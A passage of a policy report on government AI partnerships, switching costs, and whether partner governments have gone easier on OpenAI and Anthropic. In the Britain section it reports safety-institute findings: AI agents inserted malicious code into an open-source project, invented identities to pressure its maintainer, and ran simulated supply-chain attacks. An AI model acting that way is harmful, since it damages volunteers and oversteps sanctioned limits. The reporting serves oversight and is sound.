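Switching supplier can be expensive for a ministry that already uses an AI service every day. Suppose a government buys a chatbot for 50,000 officials at $15 a month each, or $9 million a year (all figures in this example are invented). To switch, it has to give every official ten hours of retraining at $40 an hour, which costs $20 million. It also has to rebuild 200 integrations, the pieces of software that connect the chatbot to its records, at $100,000 each, which costs another $20 million. The total of $40 million is more than four years of fees.

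This gives the supplier some room to raise its price. If it charged 50% more, the government would pay an extra $4.5 million a year. Switching to a competitor at the old price would avoid that increase, but the savings would take almost nine years to cover the cost of switching. A finance ministry would probably accept the increase, though reluctantly.

The risk of having to switch supplier gives the supplier much less protection against a regulator. In the earlier enforcement example, the government stood to gain $100 million by acting. A 10% chance of having to spend $40 million on a new supplier has an expected cost of only $4 million.

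A sudden cut-off is worse than a planned move, because the officials have no service while the programmers rebuild. If each of the 50,000 officials lost one hour a week for six months, at $40 an hour, that would cost $52 million, more than the $40 million cost of the move itself. With six months' warning, the government could avoid most of that loss, but it would still have to pay for the move.

AI agents that write code should make switching supplier cheaper. They can often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and much of an integration consists of such tasks. But code may be only half the cost. The rest is spent on testing the system against real records, getting security approval and working out how the old system handled unusual cases that nobody documented.

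| What changes | Retraining | Integrations | Total | Years of fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20m | $20m | $40m | 4.4 |
| Agents cut the cost of coding by 90% | $20m | $11m | $31m | 3.4 |
| Agents also halve the cost of testing and approval | $20m | $6m | $26m | 2.9 |
| Officials also need only two hours of retraining | $4m | $6m | $10m | 1.1 |

Even if the integrations were free, retraining would still cost $20 million. The last row matters most. Two hours of retraining may be realistic for a chatbot, since the main ones look and work much alike, but ten could be too few for officials who do their daily work through one company's agents. At the same invented prices, ten hours for each of Estonia's 4,600 teachers would cost about $1.8 million, which a state could afford.

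Cheaper coding can also make a supplier harder to leave. A ministry that can build an integration for $30,000 instead of $100,000 may build 1,000 of them, and moving those would cost $30 million, more than moving the original 200 would have cost. If OpenAI cut off a government that relied on its coding agent to write software, the government would need a competitor's agent to help it switch.

### Europe's alternatives

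In June 2026 the EU presented its Technological Sovereignty Package, a set of proposals to reduce reliance on American technology companies. The strong European standard mentioned earlier would apply to few cloud contracts, but those could still matter if they covered the services a state most needs.

European cloud companies can take over storage and ordinary computing from an American provider. Meinhardt and colleagues note that the European Central Bank chose France's OVHcloud for its digital euro project, and Germany's STACKIT markets itself as a step towards an independent Europe. But these companies still buy American chips for AI, so switching to them reduces a government's exposure to the CLOUD Act more than its dependence on Nvidia.

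The best-known European supplier of models is Mistral, which releases many of its models with open weights but has foreign partners of its own, Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's MGX. Germany's Aleph Alpha has agreed to join the Canadian company Cohere. A Canadian owner may still be enough for a government whose main worry is an order from Washington. Norway seems to take this view. In March 2026 it signed a joint statement with Canada on digital sovereignty, and Tung spoke of wanting "robust options" in AI and large language models, according to the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Norway collaborating with Canada on digital sovereignty and AI* (2026).

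Britain planned to launch a Sovereign AI Fund on 16 April 2026, a week after OpenAI's pause, according to the UK Government's *Dame Chi Onwurah Tech Sovereignty Letter Response*. The fund invests in start-ups that might one day lead the world in areas such as computing, but none of them will replace a frontier model soon.

The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they are some months behind the best proprietary models. A European government may not want a Chinese model to handle its records, even on its own machines, but American and European open-weight models are usually further behind. Meinhardt and colleagues found that most companies selling models in local languages start from American open-weight models. As explained earlier, these models still protect a country against a cut-off.

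A delay of some months matters little to a ministry that can use an older model. It could lose its contract with OpenAI and carry on, provided it had the computers to run a replacement. An agency that needs the newest model has only a few suppliers to choose from, and all of them have to obey the US government.

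## Whether partner governments have gone easier on the firms

Evidence that a government had gone easier on an AI firm might include dropped investigations, reduced fines, delayed laws, withheld critical findings or renewed contracts that it had good grounds to refuse. Several partner governments have a public record on at least some of these, but it is short because most of the deals are less than two years old.

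### What would count as evidence

Comparing a government's conduct before and after its deal can mislead, because something else may explain both the deal and the change in conduct. For example, voters might elect a government that is keen on AI, which signs with OpenAI in March and shelves an AI bill in June. The deal may appear to be the reason the bill was shelved, when the election explains both. Comparing partner countries with other countries has the selection problem noted earlier.

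A better question is whether a government treats its partner more gently than a rival firm accused of something similar. If a regulator received a hypothetical 20 serious complaints about each firm before the partnership and 20 more about each afterwards, a researcher could compare how it handled the two firms in each period.

| Firm | Investigated before the deal | Investigated after the deal | Change |
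|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | −20 points |
| Rival | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −25 points |

The regulator halved its investigations of both the partner and the rival, which had no deal, so a budget cut or a general change of policy is a likelier explanation than the deal. If the regulator had still investigated ten complaints about the rival, the deal would be the likeliest explanation.

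This test detects favouritism towards one firm. It can miss a government that has become protective of the whole industry, because that government would go easier on the rival too. Detecting that requires comparing the country with similar countries that have no deals, which brings back the problem that governments already friendly to AI sign first. The test also needs many comparable cases, and no country has close to 20 against a single frontier developer.

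### Britain

Britain has the fullest record. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, also works directly with the developers. The institute's blog lists a research agreement with Google DeepMind, a partnership with Microsoft, and "voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI.

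| Date | Agreements | Rules and findings |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Government's MoU with Anthropic | The Guardian reports that ministers have delayed an AI bill |
| July 2025 | Government's MoU with OpenAI | |
| December 2025 | Institute's research MoU with Google DeepMind | |
| March 2026 | | Government shelves a copyright exemption for AI training |
| May 2026 | Institute's partnership with Microsoft | King's Speech contains no AI bill |
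| August 2026 | | Institute discloses misconduct by Anthropic and OpenAI models |
| September 2026 | | Institute reports simulated attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| October 2026 | | Institute publishes its investigation of Anthropic's Mythos 5 |
| November 2026 | | Prime minister calls for independent checks on developers |
| December 2026 | | Institute reports that two OpenAI models beat its hardest hacking test |

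The institute has reasons to hold back. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which signed both of the government's memoranda. It also relies on firms for access to their models, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, and a firm that disliked a report could withdraw that access.

Even so, the AI Security Institute has published many findings that reflect badly on the firms. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project during a test and had invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the institute named models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. In September the institute found that GPT-6 Astra made similar attacks in 29.2% of simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models, according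 to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026).

The October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), re-created the test in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were not real. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models showed similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

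The December finding was probably less unwelcome, because a report that a product is extremely capable can help to sell it, unlike a report that it attacked a volunteer programmer. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's cyber team, explains that the testers had not planted a way into the network and ran the tests without the safeguards that public users encounter. The result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the model's hacking ability.

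These reports are good evidence that the agreements haven't silenced the institute, but weaker evidence that it would defy a firm, because the firms cooperated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out alongside the institute's October report and acknowledged that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Outsiders don't know what the institute would do if a developer threatened to withdraw a model over a draft report. The institute's reports can embarrass a firm or inform a regulator, but the institute itself can't fine anyone or block a release.

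A comparison with rivals shows little favouritism. OpenAI and Anthropic both have agreements, and both received criticism. The institute also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking, a milder finding than those about its partners. By late October 2026 the institute's blog had posts about particular models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, but none about a particular Google model. This gap is harder to interpret. Perhaps Google's models were less striking, or Google agreed to less publication.

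Another British regulator, Ofcom, did act against a firm without a comparable agreement. In January 2026 Ofcom, which enforces online safety law, opened an investigation into X after Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced sexualised images of real people. Ofcom had no case against OpenAI, but that doesn't establish that it was favouring a partner, because the two firms' products hadn't done the same thing on the same scale.

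### The missing British AI bill

The best evidence of British leniency is the absence of a promised AI law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but two years later the government still had no bill. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative plans, announced 37 bills, none to regulate AI further, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. One would let businesses test AI products under a temporary relaxation of existing rules.

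In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. The government has no timetable for a bill.

The delay is hard to attribute to OpenAI's memorandum, because the Guardian reported it five months before the memorandum, in February 2025. The newspaper attributed the delay to a wish to stay in line with the Trump administration. Anthropic's memorandum dates from that same month, but a non-binding agreement seems unlikely to have changed the legislative programme within days. Pressure from Washington is the more plausible explanation, and it would have existed without either deal.

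The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a different reason in the autumn of 2026. Narayan said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made developing a frontier language model illegal. The minister therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit but seldom commits a crime.

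Copyright is also a poor substitute for a safety law, because most of the models that British people use are trained in other countries. Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence any had taken place in Britain. But Narayan was defending the rule that OpenAI had complained about when it paused Stargate UK in April. A government anxious to win OpenAI back would have been more likely to promise to change the rule.

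Andy Burnham, who became prime minister after the May speech, has taken a firmer public line. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction. The day before, the AI Security Institute had warned in a letter that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and beneficial use. Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside the labs, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

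The government is asking firms to do these things voluntarily. Liam Byrne, an MP on the committee, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the labs had themselves said intervention was needed. That makes the speech weaker evidence of independence than it sounds, because the government was proposing something its partners say they want. A proper test would be whether the government would impose a legal duty that Anthropic or OpenAI opposed.

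Burnham wants international principles before a British law, and hopes the G20 will agree on them at its summit in November 2027. A sensible reason for this order is that a common rule is harder for a firm to escape. But it also gives the firms at least another year without a British law unless ministers act sooner, which Burnham accepted might be necessary.

The change of prime minister offers weak evidence that ministers are reluctant to criticise deals they announced themselves. Burnham was mayor of Greater Manchester when the previous government signed its memoranda, so he had no deal of his own to defend. His tougher tone may reflect that freedom, but the alarming run of test results in the same months could also explain it.

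### Two countries and one data leak

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Regulators in Italy and South Korea imposed penalties of very different sizes on OpenAI over the incident, long before either country had a partnership with the company.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT within days, as described earlier. In November 2024 it decided on a €15 million fine, announced the following month. Beyond the leak, the Garante had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and did not tell people enough about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. OpenAI replied that the decision undermined Italy's ambitions in AI, as Gülen (2024) reported in *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT*. In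 saying so, OpenAI invited ministers to treat a privacy case as a cost to the national economy, though it did not threaten to leave.

The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined the alleged breaches, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains, so it didn't clear OpenAI of them. Under EU privacy law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no office in the EU when the leak happened, but it set up a European headquarters in Dublin while the Garante was investigating.

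A judge, not the Garante or a ministry, cancelled OpenAI's fine in Italy because of where the company had put its headquarters. The ruling came two months after Italy's conference of university rectors joined OpenAI's education programme in January 2026. That timing could suggest leniency, but the court had already suspended the fine ten months before the rectors joined. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* treats the ruling as an example of a structural weakness that regulators and scholars have described for years.

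Ireland now has the lead, and it depends unusually heavily on American technology companies because a few of them pay much of its corporation tax. The Irish authority has nevertheless imposed some of the largest privacy fines in Europe, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023, though in that case the other European authorities overruled it and insisted on a fine. So a regulator in a dependent country can still impose a heavy penalty when other countries can force it to act.

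South Korea fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about €2,500, for reporting the leak late. The leak had affected 687 people there. Italy's fine was roughly 6,000 times as large, though it covered much more. South Korea imposed its fine before its science ministry signed an agreement with OpenAI in October 2025, so the small amount is not evidence that it was favouring a partner.

South Korea's later treatment of AI firms is also hard to attribute to the deal. Its parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, ten months before the agreement. The law took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. That grace period applies to every firm, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

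Both countries also acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer without a partnership. Italy's Garante blocked its app in January 2025, and DeepSeek withdrew the app from South Korean app stores the next month after the privacy regulator intervened. These decisions also came before the Italian and South Korean partnerships with OpenAI. Nothing comparable has happened with OpenAI since, but if it sent users' data abroad in a similar way now, the speed of the same regulators' response could be compared with how fast they acted against DeepSeek.

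### The delay to the EU's AI Act

The EU has eased its main AI law, the AI Act, since the partnerships began. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the act's requirements. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in May 2026, after failing to agree in April, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before the original requirements would have applied.

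The delay covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, mark exams or assess loan applications. Stand-alone systems of this kind now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. Systems built into products such as lifts or toys have until August 2028.

The postponed rules are mostly not the ones that bind OpenAI or Anthropic as makers of general-purpose models, so the delay is weak evidence that OpenAI's partners wanted to protect the company in particular. The Commission's AI Office gained its full powers to enforce the general-purpose rules on 2 August 2026, as originally planned, according to ComplexDiscovery. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amending law also banned some further uses of AI and expanded the AI Office's role.

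The firms still benefit indirectly from the delay to the high-risk rules, because a bank or school can buy AI now and deal with the paperwork later. Education is one of the areas affected, and OpenAI's European deals are mostly with schools and universities. But the rules cover uses such as admissions and marking, and may not apply to a chatbot that helps a pupil revise.

Pressure for the delay came from many sources. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had also called for one, and American technology companies and the Trump administration wanted lighter rules. No evidence has emerged that Estonia, Greece or Malta pressed harder than countries without an OpenAI deal, and the delay had enough support without them.

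OpenAI was lobbying in Brussels before its partnerships began. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had urged officials not to class general-purpose systems such as its own as high-risk. A firm can ask for a weaker law without a sovereign AI deal, although a deal may make officials more receptive.

The most telling European case involves the French firm Mistral. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules in the AI Act for the most general models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral had lobbied for this, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and owned shares in it. The final law kept binding rules, so the campaign succeeded only in part. The case is decent evidence that governments will defend an AI firm in which they see a national interest. But France wanted a domestic champion, which is a stronger motive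 than keeping a foreign supplier happy. This suggests that governments will go easiest on a foreign partner when the partnership makes it seem like a national firm.

### State ownership and foreign investment in other industries

No Emirati regulator is known to have investigated or fined OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, and the UAE's funds own shares in all three. This provides almost no evidence about the effect of the shares, because the UAE has no earlier record of restraining AI developers to compare it with, and its regulators don't publish enough to reveal a case they considered and dropped.

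Older industries offer much larger samples. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared publicly and privately owned facilities in the United States, covering more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act and more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act. Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely to break the air pollution rules, and regulators were about 20% less likely to fine public offenders than private ones. For water utilities, the difference in formal enforcement was only about 3%.

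This is fairly strong evidence that regulators go easier on what the state owns, because public and private plants face the same law. It applies less well to a Gulf fund's holding in OpenAI, because a city owns all of its water utility and its residents pay the fine through their bills, while a state with a stake of under 1% bears almost none of a fine. If leniency grows with the share owned, a stake that small could have too little effect to measure.

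The effect of foreign investment on regulation seems to depend on how corrupt a country's officials are. In *Endogenous Pollution Havens* (2006), Matthew Cole, Robert Elliott and Per Fredriksson examined data on 33 countries. They found that more foreign investment was associated with weaker environmental rules where officials were corrupt and stricter rules where they were not. They argue that foreign and local companies lobby together against pollution taxes, but succeed only with governments that are open to lobbying. However, countries do not receive investment at random, so something else could have driven both the investment and the rules.

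The result fits the earlier point about separating regulators from the officials who make deals. It also suggests that there may be no general answer about sovereign AI partnerships, since the same data centre could weaken regulation in one country and leave it intact, or even strengthen it, in another. But environmental rules differ greatly from safety tests for frontier models, because a government can measure lead or sulphur without the polluter's help, while it usually needs the developer's cooperation to find out what an unreleased model can do.

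### Hiring former ministers

OpenAI announced in December 2025 that George Osborne would run OpenAI for Countries from London. Two months earlier, Anthropic had appointed the former prime minister Rishi Sunak as an adviser, according to AGCC's *Former chancellor George Osborne hired by OpenAI*. Sunak's government had founded the AI Security Institute. In the Guardian column *George Osborne has a new job in tech*, Stokel-Walker compares such appointments to those made by oil, pharmaceutical and defence companies, and argues that the largest AI firms increasingly act like "quasi-governments" with their own diplomats.

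There is a reasonable case for the appointments. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said governments want help working out what AI means for their economic plans and the services they run, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025). A former finance minister knows how a treasury makes decisions and can warn a company that a promise won't survive the next budget. Sunak could also explain to Anthropic why governments want to test its models.

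Former ministers may sell access to old colleagues, and serving ministers may avoid offending a possible employer. Research on lobbying supports the point about access. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that Washington lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much as before, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection. Osborne's connections in London should be less valuable now, because he left the Treasury in 2016 and his party is in opposition.

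Political connections can also affect safety. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared Chinese companies in dangerous industries in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015). Workers at companies whose senior executives had held high government posts died at two to three times the rate of workers at other companies, and the pattern held when they compared the same company over time. In years without deaths, inspectors reported fewer serious violations at the connected companies. The effect was weaker in provinces where safety officials had to meet safety targets to win promotion. China's political system makes these connections unusually powerful, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to Britain, but the finding about promotion may well apply there because it concerns what a regulator gains by being strict.

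The prospect of a private job doesn't always make officials lenient. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues tracked 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, across 284 civil cases. Lawyers who later joined firms that defended companies against the regulator had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. An AI firm that recruits a politician is less likely to want a record of tough enforcement, though a firm that wants people to believe its safety claims might value one.

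There is little sign so far that Osborne's appointment has made the British government more lenient towards OpenAI. In the year after it, the government shelved the copyright exemption, did not rescue Stargate UK when it stalled, and published critical findings about OpenAI's models. However, Osborne's job is to win partners around the world, and any private conversations with finance ministries in other countries would not appear in the public record.

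### OpenAI's offer to oversight bodies

In August 2026 OpenAI also promised $5 million in training, technical support and product credits to democratic bodies that check how governments use AI for national security (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). It will work with these bodies on tools for examining the records behind an agency's AI-assisted decisions, including what the system received, what it produced and which other software it used.

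The oversight bodies probably do need help. If an intelligence agency uses AI to sort through millions of messages, a few lawyers reading paper files can check only a tiny sample. In its principles for national security work, OpenAI accepts that giving any government powerful AI risks concentrating power, and it would be strange to sell the AI while leaving the overseers without it. The terms also contain sensible protections. The oversight bodies keep control of their evidence and findings, and OpenAI intends the tools to work with other developers' models where feasible.

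The oversight bodies check government agencies, not OpenAI, so the offer creates a conflict only in some cases. Suppose an agency wrongly puts someone on a watch list. If an officer ignored the system's warning, OpenAI has no reason to mind what the reviewers find. But if its model misread the file, reviewers OpenAI has trained would be using OpenAI's tools to decide whether OpenAI's product was at fault. Even if everyone acts in good faith, a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

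The sum is too small to buy much loyalty. Split equally among 20 bodies, it would be $250,000 each, perhaps enough to employ one or two engineers for a year. Habit may matter more, because a review team trained on one company's free tools may keep using them after the credits run out.

OpenAI plans to spend the money over the year to August 2027. An oversight body that accepts the training could still protect itself by paying for its own engineer and running disputed cases through a competitor's model. If a recipient published a finding against an OpenAI model, that would be the first real evidence about whether the help had compromised the recipient.
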